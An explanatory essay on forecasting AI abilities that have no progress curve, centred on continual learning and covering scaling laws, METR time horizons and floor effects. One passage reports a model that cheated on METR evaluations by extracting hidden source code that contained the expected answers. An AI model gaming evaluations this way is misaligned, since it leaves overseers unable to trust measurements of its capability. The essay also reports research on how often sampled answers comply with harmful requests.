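# Forecasting AI capabilities that have no progress curve, with continual learning as the main case

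## Forecasting a capability that has no progress curve

AI capability forecasting means estimating what AI systems will be able to do and when. Most forecasters collect past systems' scores on a test, fit a line or curve to them, and extrapolate. Some abilities have no trend to extrapolate, either because nobody has tested for them or because every system so far has scored at or near zero. In 2025 the standard example was continual learning, which means improving from experience after release and keeping the improvement without losing earlier abilities. In *Continual Learning - The Missing Piece of AGI*, Christian Henning (2025) argued that this gap made it impossible to predict when human-level AI would arrive.

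A forecast in the strict sense gives the probability that a defined event will happen by a certain date. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) includes one from Adam Khoja, who puts a 50% chance on some company publicly releasing, by the end of 2028, a model that scores above 95% on a particular test of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most cognitive work at human level). He puts the chance at 80% by the end of 2030. After newer models came out, Khoja wrote that they had made him more confident in those numbers. The article also reports a remark by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who said in September 2025 that AI would outdo Nobel laureates in a wide range of fields by the end of 2026 or 2027. Clark's remark gives an approximate date but no probability, and there is no agreed way to tell whether it came true.

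The wording of the event can matter more than anything else in the forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), which language models drafted and researchers checked for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The survey's median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. For the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work, the median was 2116, 69 years later.

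Most forecasts use data from benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. When successive systems take the same benchmark under comparable conditions, their scores form a progress curve, plotted against time or a resource such as the computing power used in training. Khoja and Hiscott give a very short one for spatial reasoning. On part of a benchmark called SPACE, OpenAI's GPT-4o (May 2024) scored 43.8% and its GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 70.8%, against a human average of 88.9%. A straight line through those two points reaches the human average about ten months later, in mid-2026. Two points are weak support for a line, but they do allow a rough extrapolation. Progress curves also stop when scores reach a benchmark's ceiling, which Sarma and colleagues say often happens to leading benchmarks within two years of release.

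### What continual learning means

A language model learns during training, when an algorithm adjusts the millions or billions of numbers inside it, called weights. The weights normally stay fixed after release, so the model does not change as people use it.

*Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* (Subramani et al., 2026) sets three conditions for effective continual learning. A system must constantly undergo persistent updates while in use, learn useful things efficiently from those updates, and not badly forget what it could already do. Whether a system updates at all is close to a yes-or-no question, but the rest is a matter of degree. The third condition addresses catastrophic forgetting, a well-known failure in which a network loses earlier abilities when it trains on something new. Other lists in the field only partly overlap with this one. *Continual Learning as Computationally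 Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, for instance, also includes retaining plasticity (staying able to learn) and keeping memory and compute use low.

Two other things look like continual learning from a distance, and a new employee in an accounts department shows the difference. Suppose first that she is a temp who reads a thick handover file every morning, works well all day on the strength of it, and comes back the next day remembering nothing. That is in-context learning: a model adapts to the information in its current input while its weights stay fixed, and the adaptation goes when the input goes. Now let her keep a notebook overnight. She can look up which client wants invoices in euros, so the facts survive, but her judgement may be no better than on her first day. That is stored memory. Continual learning is what one hopes to see in a permanent employee after six months. She catches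 a doubtful invoice from a supplier she has never dealt with, because of the hundreds she has handled, and she still knows the double-entry bookkeeping she arrived with. (The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who made on-the-job learning a familiar yardstick in these debates, put his median date for AI that learns like this at 2032.)

Henning makes the same distinction between memory and learning. Networks such as the Neural Turing Machine and the Differentiable Neural Computer can read from and write to an external memory. He grants that mastering such a memory would be real progress on storage, but a continual learner must also refine its internal representations, generalise across tasks and adapt as the world changes.

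In practice, the boundary of continual learning is unclear. Subramani and colleagues count persistent updates to a model's notes, tools and surrounding software as well as to its weights. They accept the text files in which coding agents keep lessons from past work as early forms of continual learning, and they treat in-context learning over a very long input as a weak form. If only changes to the weights count, today's products have much less continual learning.

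### How two models came to score zero

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) quantify the gap. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of cognitive skills. They base their list of skills on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory from psychology, which sorts human mental abilities into broad groups using about a century of statistical work on how people's test scores vary together. The list has ten domains worth ten points each, so a score of 100 means AGI. They weight the domains equally because they take no position on which abilities matter most in a machine, and they accept that other weightings could be reasonable.

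| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-4 scored zero in four domains. GPT-5 scored above zero in three of them, and its only remaining zero was in long-term memory storage, defined as the capability to continually learn new information.

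To test that domain, the tester shows the model some information, lets other experience go by, and then asks about that information in a new session, with external tools such as internet search switched off. Without the new session, the model could reread the earlier text in its input, and the test would measure working memory. The delay is 48 hours' worth of experience for most items and a week's worth for others.

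Four of the ten points are for associative memory. After being introduced to several invented people, the model must identify the botanist. It must also follow a user's standing preference, such as using the Oxford comma, without a reminder, and carry out a procedure it has been taught when given only its name. Three points are for remembering the gist of stories, films and past conversations. The last three are for exact recall, for example of a phone number, a circuit diagram or a set of 10 to 20 words. For the word set, the model must recall at least 90% of the words and add almost none that were not in it.

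Both models scored zero in all three groups. The paper reports only these subtotals, not results for individual items, so readers cannot tell whether either model came close on any item. The tasks are a specification rather than a fixed dataset, and people grade them by hand. Henning complains that the paper gives little detail on the scoring of individual capabilities. The paper's discussion section describes long-term storage as "near 0%", which is slightly softer than the zeros in the table.

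Khoja, who also co-authored the definition, and Hiscott attribute the zero to how developers build these models. Developers freeze the weights after training, and every session starts from the same state. If the tester also removes outside tools, the model has almost no way to carry Tuesday's phone number into Thursday's session. Users get around this by feeding the model very long inputs, such as a whole codebase. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", in which strong working memory compensates for a missing long-term store, and they say it fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

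Critics have asked how much the zero ought to count. With ten equal weights, a model could score 90 and remember nothing from the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that such a system would have a form of amnesia, so they recommend reporting the whole profile along with the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system could be called generally intelligent if it retains nothing new across sessions. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the published scores with other averages, including the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root, so one score near zero greatly lowers the result even when the others are high.

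### Henning's argument

Henning takes the zero as the starting point for a claim about forecasting. Set out in premises, his argument runs:

1. Forecasts of AI capabilities rest on curves of incremental progress.
2. Continual learning has no such curve.
3. So nobody can predict when continual learning will arrive.
4. If AGI requires continual learning, confident timelines for AGI have no foundation.

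He points to scaling laws in language, vision and reasoning to show the reliance on curves. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, the amount of training data or the computing power used to train it. It lets a developer estimate how well a larger model will perform before building it.

His evidence that continual learning has no curve is mainly the table from Hendrycks and colleagues, which he reads as "zero progress, with no measurable trajectory forward". He adds that the systems cannot update their own weights after deployment and have no structured control over an external memory. What passes for learning after training is a person or retrieval program putting the right text into the input, and that information is lost when the input overflows. He imagines a home robot that cannot remember which plants it watered last week.

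Henning writes that a confident AGI timeline is an illusion if continual learning is a prerequisite for AGI and we have no understanding of how to approach it mechanistically, meaning no idea what to build. The second condition is separate from the lack of a progress curve. Someone could agree that there are no scores to extrapolate and still think engineers have a fair notion of where to start.

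The essay's conclusion also appears in a stronger and a weaker form. According to the subtitle, the absence of continual learning makes AGI's arrival impossible to predict, and the final part's heading describes AGI timelines as unknowable. The essay's last sentence rules out only confident timelines. That weaker claim, unlike the stronger one, still allows a forecast that spreads honest probabilities over a wide range of dates.

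Khoja gives a 50% chance that a model will score above 95 on the AGI test by the end of 2028. A model with zero for long-term storage cannot score above 90, so a score above 95 needs more than half of the storage points. His forecast therefore implies at least a 50% chance that a model will earn that many storage points by the same date. Khoja and Hiscott start from the same storage score of zero as Henning, who cites storage as a domain with no trajectory. They call it the most uncertain of the remaining gaps, because they think ordinary engineering can probably close the others, while this one needs a breakthrough, perhaps on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024.

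### Three situations behind "no measurable progress"

A phrase like "no measurable progress" can describe quite different states of the evidence, and what a forecaster can do next depends on which one applies.

A capability may have no progress curve because nobody has tested for it. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) claims that earlier benchmarks did not require a system to discover hidden structure from experience and then use it to do better on later tasks. Benchmark developers have an incentive to stress what earlier benchmarks lacked, and *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) lists several related tests, including a 2025 benchmark that arranges software problems into sequences. But *Continual Learning Bench* notes that nobody had evaluated frontier systems on that benchmark. Leading models therefore had no results on this skill until benchmarks began to measure it in 2026,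 and they could have been improving steadily before then.

Two models, more than two years apart, both scored zero when tested on long-term memory storage. On other tests, a model with almost no skill can score well above zero. IntPhys 2, a benchmark from Meta, tests whether a model can tell if the events in a video are physically plausible. Random guessing would be right about half the time, so a score slightly above 50% would mean almost no skill. Khoja and Hiscott report that the best models in 2025 did only slightly better than chance.

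The retrieval row of the table does have a progress curve, but it is flat. Models can do part of the job, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 4 points out of 10. Each earned four of the six points for fluency, which includes tasks such as listing uses for a pencil in a minute, and none of the four for avoiding hallucination, the confident statement of falsehoods. To earn those four, a model must hallucinate on fewer than 5% of the questions in a factual quiz called SimpleQA, without using tools. GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30%.

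The status of continual learning in October 2025 depends on how it is defined. The table uses long-term storage as a proxy, which testers had measured twice, finding zero both times. Henning separates learning from memory and insists that learning means getting better at the work. By that definition, continual learning was closer to unmeasured in the leading models. His second premise covers both definitions. A later score above zero on the same recall tests would count against it under the first, and a first set of results from a test of improvement would count against it under the second.

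## How extrapolation turns a progress curve into a forecast

Henning's first premise is that AI forecasts are based on curves of past progress. The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose the best available system scored 10% on a benchmark in the first year, 25% in the second and 50% in the third. A forecaster would extrapolate from these scores to predict the fourth year's score.

The best straight line through the percentages gives about 68% for the fourth year but an impossible 108% for the sixth. Forecasters usually avoid this by converting each score to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A score of 10% means odds of 1 to 9 and log-odds of −2.20. For 25% the log-odds are −1.10, and for 50% they are 0. The three values are 1.10 apart, so the obvious projection is another 1.10, which corresponds to odds of 3 to 1, or 75%.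 The projection for the year after that is 90%. On a graph of percentages, this path is an S-shaped logistic curve, or sigmoid, which rises slowly near 0%, fastest around 50% and slowly again near 100%.

The forecast needs an error range because each score is an estimate from a sample of questions. If the benchmark has 100 questions, a score of 10% has a standard error of three percentage points. With a first score of 7%, the same fit would give about 80% for the fourth year, and with 13% it would give about 71%.

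If all three scores were zero, the odds of success would also be 0. The logarithm of 0 is undefined, so there would be no slope to project. A forecaster could still get a result from the software by replacing each zero with a small number such as 0.1%, but the line would then be flat, and the forecast for every future year would be the 0.1% that the forecaster entered.

Published forecasts go through the same steps with more data. The forecaster chooses a measure, collects comparable scores, fits a function, projects its input (here the calendar year) and reads off the result with its error. Comparable scores can be hard to find because a model's score also depends on its harness, the software around it that supplies its tools. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems. The model solved about 33% of them with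 a deliberately simple harness and 62% with the best public one. A series that mixed the two kinds of score could show progress where only the harness had changed, so they made separate forecasts for January 2026, of 54% with the simple harness and 87% with the best ones.

The result is meaningful only if four conditions hold. The measure has to be valid, so that a higher score means more of the ability being forecast. Scores have to vary above the floor. The relation between the input and the score has to stay stable beyond the range of the data. And the input has to be predictable. Calendar time is perfectly predictable, and Sarma and colleagues say trends in computing power also carry a genuine predictive signal, because they follow from the economics of hardware. Both scores for long-term memory storage are zero, and without variation nobody can check whether a relation is stable.

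### From computing power to loss

The smoothest curves in the field describe loss. In pretraining, the main stage of a language model's training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word or word fragment in a text. The more probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next, the lower its loss. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues showed that loss falls predictably over many orders of magnitude as developers add resources. Hoffmann and colleagues popularised the usual formula in 2022:

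L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of word fragments in its training text. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data, since no model can predict text perfectly. A/N^a is the penalty for limited model size, and B/D^b is the penalty for limited data. Researchers find E, A, B, a and b by training many smaller models and fitting the formula to their losses. If a were 0.3, ten times as many weights would halve the size penalty and leave the data penalty unchanged.

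Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so on a fixed compute budget, a larger model has to train on less text. With the best split between the two, the part of the loss above E is proportional to compute raised to the power −ab/(a + b). If a and b were both 0.3, ten times the compute would reduce that part by about 29%.

The two founding papers disagreed about how to split computing power between model size and data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Kaplan's group recommended increasing model size much faster than data, and that early language models got too little training as a result. Hoffmann's group found that the two should grow at the same rate. Later researchers traced the disagreement to details of method that matter most in small models, such as how each group counted weights and tuned its training runs. Both groups had smooth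 curves, but Kaplan's group still gave bad advice about larger models.

The 2026 paper also tests how many combinations of training settings researchers must try to find a curve. It fits the formula to models with 4 to 34 million weights and checks it on one with 268 million. With four combinations at each size, no law was visible. With 16 the results were too noisy to use, with 64 the law was recognisable, and with 256 it was accurate. Researchers may therefore miss a curve that exists because they tried too few combinations.

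Long extrapolations remained a problem even with careful tuning. Fits to independent samples of small models agreed near the data but diverged further out, because a distant forecast depends mostly on E, which is hard to estimate from small models. This affected a comparison of two network designs. One scaled better over the tested sizes, and it stayed ahead in the extrapolation if both designs shared the same E. If each had its own E, the other appeared to overtake it at larger sizes.

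### From loss to success at a task

Most users care about whether a model can fix their code, and loss does not measure that. The usual forecast therefore has another step, from loss to the score on a task. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, describe the standard choice, a separate logistic curve for each task. One way to write it is:

score = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(k(L − M)))

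Here c is the score of a model with no skill, such as 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and d is the highest score the curve can reach. M is the loss at which the score is halfway between c and d, and k sets how sharply the score rises as the loss L falls. A developer calculates the planned model's loss with the first formula and puts it into this one. Where the curve is steep, a small error in the predicted loss causes a large error in the predicted score.

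Some researchers skip the intermediate step. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) proposes a power law that relates training compute directly to the logarithm of accuracy, and reports that the law fits results on several popular benchmarks well. The simplest version requires a fixed ratio of training text to model size.

Both routes normally require a family of models that one developer trained in the same way at several sizes, which few people can afford. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, instead used models that other people had already released. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Models that do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the others,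 so a few numbers per model can summarise their scores. They found these numbers with principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique. The first accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models, and the first three together for about 97%.

Their observational scaling law treats those few numbers, S, as the measure of scale:

log-odds of error on a new task ≈ α + β · S

S ≈ ν + θ · log(training compute)

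The constants α and β depend on the task and are the same for every model, while ν and θ depend on the model family and describe how efficiently its developer turns compute into ability. A forecaster can estimate the first line from any models with published scores, even if their developers keep the training compute secret. Ruan and his co-authors used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict how GPT-4 would do on tests of agents (systems that take actions over many steps). They also predicted some "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly at a certain scale. They checked their predictions against existing models that they had left out of the fit, and also published their fitted laws in advance for testing on later models.

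The approach uses a curve from other tasks to forecast a capability that has no curve of its own. But forecasters can estimate β only if some models already score above zero on the new task. On the 2025 AGI test, GPT-5 far outscored GPT-4 overall, but both scored zero on storage. Those two results are equally consistent with an ability that appears after a little more general progress and one that never responds to it.

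Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways to predict a benchmark score from either training compute or release date. Two predict the score directly, two first predict Ruan's first component, and two first predict Elo, a rating based on users' comparisons of different models' answers. They fitted each method to the older models in a set of 38 and used it to predict the scores of the newer ones. The table gives the typical error (root mean square), in percentage points, for the models that were the best of their time.

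| Route to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the first component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Few models led the field at any one time, so these figures are noisy. Still, release date did better than compute on both indirect routes, and it is the only input that remains public for most leading models. Pimpale and colleagues say there is no inherent reason for a date to affect performance. Release date stands in for better algorithms and larger training runs, and a forecast from dates assumes that both will continue at their past pace.

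### Trends over calendar time

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, produces the best-known trend of this kind. It gives AI agents more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each task takes a human expert, usually by paying skilled people to do it. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR then uses each agent's successes and failures to fit a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. Task length is the time a person needs, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a two-hour task.

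Unlike a percentage score, a time horizon has no upper limit, and if it doubles at a steady rate, it forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and noted that the pace might have picked up in 2024. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists time horizons of four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 35 months, or one doubling every 4.7 months.

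A forecast of whether the doubling will continue depends on the choice of curve. METR uses an exponential because it fitted the data up to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. METR also rejects the logistic curve, which would imply a ceiling, because there has been no sign of slowing. A logistic curve looks like an exponential at first, so small differences in the early data can produce very different ceilings. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes a team at Wharton who drew a flattening curve through METR's data in early 2026. The next model's result was well off that curve.

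The same essay suggests that, by default, we should expect a trend nobody can explain to last about as long again as it already has. If the present era of AI progress began in 2019, this rule gives a median of seven more years, with a 22% chance of less than two. The calculation assumes a Pareto distribution, and the essay's author admits he doesn't know what that assumption would mean for AI. The failed predictions of slowdown that he cites are also hand-picked, and the essay includes a trend that did flatten, the airspeed record, at about 3,500 km/h.

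In 2026 METR's curve became unreliable at the top of its scale. To place a model on the curve, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it cannot. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR could put hardly any upper limit on its ability. Lee reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

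METR (2026) found a different problem in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer, so a recorded success did not always show that it could do the task. METR said the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated these attempts.

METR extended the scale in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks that would take people far longer, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review. The exponential trend continued on tasks whose success a program can check. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information as reporting that OpenAI's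 GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but they show how a forecaster would use the curve. A four-week task is two doublings away, which takes about seven months at that pace and 14 at the original one.

Models did much worse on work that calls for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. The time-horizon curve is therefore good evidence about checkable tasks and weaker evidence about research as a whole.

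One way to keep a curve going when a test becomes too easy is to link many tests together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI uses the same method, with rescaled numbers, for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The method gives every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D, and sets

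score = σ(s(C − D))

where σ is the function that turns log-odds back into a percentage and s is the steepness of the benchmark. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. GPT-2 and its predecessor would both get 0% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, but easier benchmarks separate them, and the models that took both easy and hard tests tie the scales together.

On this scale GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, and the best models had been improving by 0.55 a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Ho and colleagues extended the line to October 2028 and got a score of about 4.4. To interpret this score, they converted it to METR's time horizon (minutes ≈ e^(3.69C − 4.58), where C is the score), which gave 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Because the time horizon grows exponentially with C, even modest uncertainty in the yearly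 rate produces a wide range after three years, with the top more than eleven times the bottom.

We can already check the forecast roughly. If we start from GPT-5's score and add 0.55 a year, the formula gives a time horizon of about 25 to 40 hours for autumn 2026, close to the working week that Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the agreement may be partly luck. The index also describes overall ability, so it can be wrong about particular kinds of task. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark, and worse on one that uses images, than their single capability number predicted.

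### How often prediction fails when there is a curve

General trends look steadier than trends on individual tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. They plotted task performance against loss and checked whether the points fell close to a straight line after a standard transformation. The points did so for only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, varied erratically, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

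The trends also changed with the experimental setup. On a question-answering test called CoQA, one collection of training text looked better than another when the researchers measured loss on ordinary web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code. The researchers also compared two research groups' results on ten shared tasks, and three tasks showed different patterns. On one of the three, a test of common sense, performance rose and fell in one group's data but followed a clean curve in the other's. On another, the trend disappeared because the models' losses were too similar to reveal it.

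The 39% figure comes from a strict test. A task fails if its scores don't follow a straight line, even if they stay flat and then rise sharply along a regular S-curve. The 2026 work on small models explains part of the instability. Models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities if they were trained on the same data, but this relation no longer holds when the data changes. The relation is useful for comparing two versions of a network, but much less useful for a forecast several years ahead, because developers keep changing their training data.

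Hu and colleagues used logistic curves to predict models' scores on 66 tasks, and gave the curves an advantage by supplying the true loss of each future model. The average error was 3.56 percentage points, but the scores varied little. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the curves missed by 3.57 points on average, while always guessing the average score from the training data would have missed by 3.87. Errors were around four times as large for model families left out of the fit as for new runs of families included in it. A neural network that learned to predict from the early part of a training run did better, with an average error of 1.99 points. All of these results are backtests on models that already existed. Sarma and colleagues point out that too few forecasts have come due to judge forecasters by their record.

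Predictions are least accurate when the known scores are close to the floor. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tried to use the results of the smallest models in a family to predict how the largest would do on hard tests. The two smallest models in the Qwen2.5 family scored near zero on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Those scores barely constrained the standard logistic curve, which predicted close to 100% for a model with 32 billion weights. The model actually scored 12%.

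The researchers make the same test easier by showing the model anywhere from none to all of a worked solution. With these hints, even small models get some answers right. Accuracy rises smoothly with the length of the hint, much as it does with the size of the model. The researchers fit one function to model size and hint length together, then use it to predict the accuracy of a large model with no hint. For Qwen2.5, the prediction was within three points of the actual accuracy. Across five model families and three tests, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3.

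The method needs a written solution to every problem and models that can use those solutions. In one model family, the smaller models scored at most 12% on school mathematics even when given the whole solution. The main results also exclude cases where every model in a family scored zero without hints, so the evidence comes from abilities that the larger models had already begun to show.

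## What a score of zero can and cannot reveal

A model that scores 0 out of 100 may still have some chance of success. If its true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of 100 straight failures is (1 − p)^100. This falls to 5% when p is about 3%, so 3% is the 95% upper bound on the success rate. For large samples, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, or 0.3% after 1,000 failures. After only ten failures, the bound is 26%, which seriously limits what a test with a few hand-graded items can show.

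Two zeros in a row can also hide a lot of progress. Suppose an older model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and its successor once in 100. The successor succeeds a hundred times as often, but it would still score 0 out of 100 more than a third of the time. Its log-odds of success have risen from −9.2 to −4.6, which is about four years of progress at the pace of the earlier worked example, where scores rose from 10% to 50% in two years. This is a floor effect, which occurs when a test is too hard or too coarse to register a difference.

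A score also depends on the number of attempts at each problem. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests, which developers train models to refuse. The model complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most likely answer. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of them. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly notes that models often fail hard mathematics and programming problems on the first try, but that repeated attempts can raise their success rate to nearly 100%.

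### What the tester managed to elicit

A failed test shows what one tester got out of a model with one set of prompts and tools. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on software problems nearly doubled with a better harness. On a harder test, the same change in harness could raise a score from zero to a respectable level.

Prompts can matter as much. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), a survey of abilities that appear only in large models, includes chain-of-thought prompting, which guides a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. This method beat ordinary prompting on mathematical word problems only in models with around 100 billion weights. Testers would have underrated those models if they had used only ordinary prompts, and would have concluded that chain-of-thought prompting didn't work if they had tried it only on small models.

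Fine-tuning, or further training on a chosen set of examples, can mislead researchers in the same way. Wei's group describes a fine-tuning method, meant to teach models to follow instructions, that made models with 8 billion weights or fewer worse and helped only much larger ones. Another group soon got a similar benefit in smaller models of a different design. So a continual learning method's failure on a small model is weak evidence that it would fail on a large one.

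The zeros for long-term memory storage apply to the model alone, because the test deliberately rules out outside help. They don't measure what the same model could do with a file of notes, or after a developer had trained it on the previous day's events.

### Exact-match scoring and the dispute over emergence

Some tests give credit only for a completely correct answer. Suppose the answer is ten tokens long (a token is a word or word fragment) and the model has the same independent chance of getting each one right. At 50% accuracy per token, the chance of a perfect answer is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. At 80% it is about 11%, and at 90% about 35%. A researcher who plotted only perfect answers would see almost nothing and then a sharp rise, although the model had been improving all along. The AGI test has a similar rule for its word set, so a model that remembers eight words out of ten fails just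 as one that remembers none does.

This arithmetic is central to a dispute about whether AI abilities arrive suddenly. Wei's group calls an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and their survey lists dozens of examples. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, and then scores jumped at 13 billion weights. They argue that nobody could have predicted such an ability just by extrapolating the scores of smaller models.

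In their 2023 paper *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo attributed apparent emergent abilities to the choice of metric. According to Quanta Magazine, they rescored addition problems to give credit for partly correct answers and found that larger models got steadily more of the digits right. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, his university's AI institute, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

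The two camps agreed more than that remark suggests. Wei's group had already warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual gains. On six of their emergent tasks, they had also found that the models' loss on the correct answers improved while the scores were still near chance. But they didn't think this settled the matter, because sharp jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right, and the smooth loss curves did not show when the score would start to rise.

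Later studies support both sides, on different tasks. *DataDecide*, a 2025 project that compared 25 collections of training text, is good evidence for finer measures. In that project, measures based on the probability of the right answer made five standard benchmarks more than 80% predictable from models trained with 0.01% of the target compute, according to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026). But *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) still found sudden rises on two common benchmarks after replacing accuracy with a continuous measure of probability.

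*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) offers a third explanation. The researchers trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They repeated the training with hundreds of random seeds, which set a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. At many model sizes, the scores fell into two clusters, one of models that could add the longer numbers and one of models that could not. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually, while the most common score jumped. The two clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure of error.

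Developers rarely train a large model more than once, so each published score is a single draw from a distribution like this. If 30% of training runs at some size would learn a skill, two runs would both fail to learn it about half the time.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside models for the cause. They used the Pythia family, whose developers trained each size of model with ten seeds and saved copies throughout training. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The model's probability for the correct next token stayed very small and then jumped between one saved copy and the next. The jump coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model draws on. When the researchers inserted a few of the new attention patterns into the copy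 saved just before the jump, that copy could do most of the task.

When successive models all score zero on a task, a finer measure sometimes shows steady improvement that a forecaster can extrapolate. In other cases the finer measure stays flat until the skill appears, so a flat result doesn't rule out the skill appearing in the next training run.

### Counting very rare successes

The most direct way to measure a success rate too low for an ordinary test to detect is to let the model make more attempts. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, using a method they call PassUntil. A model generated answers to a problem until one or two passed an automatic check or it had made about 100,000 attempts. If the first success came on attempt 20,000, they estimated the success rate at 1 in 20,000.

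They also derived the curve that such rates should follow. The probability of a correct answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and each of those depends on the model's loss, which falls as a power of model size. If the loss can fall to zero on the right answer, this gives

success rate ≈ e^(−c/N^a)

where N is the number of weights and c and a are constants to fit. To test the formula, they trained two series of models and used those with 30 million to 1.5 billion weights to predict the results of one with 2.4 billion. The most detailed version of the method, which fits a separate curve to each problem and uses the loss on reference answers to help with the hardest ones, gave these predictions:

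| Test | Predicted success rate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Programming (first series) | 5.99% | 5.99% |
| Programming (second series) | 4.40% | 4.28% |
| Understanding dates | 0.352% | 0.346% |
| Naming films from emoji | 0.311% | 0.261% |

The first row is the paper's main result, and the prediction in the last row is about 19% too high. Even so, the researchers predicted success rates below 1% that an ordinary test could easily have recorded as zero.

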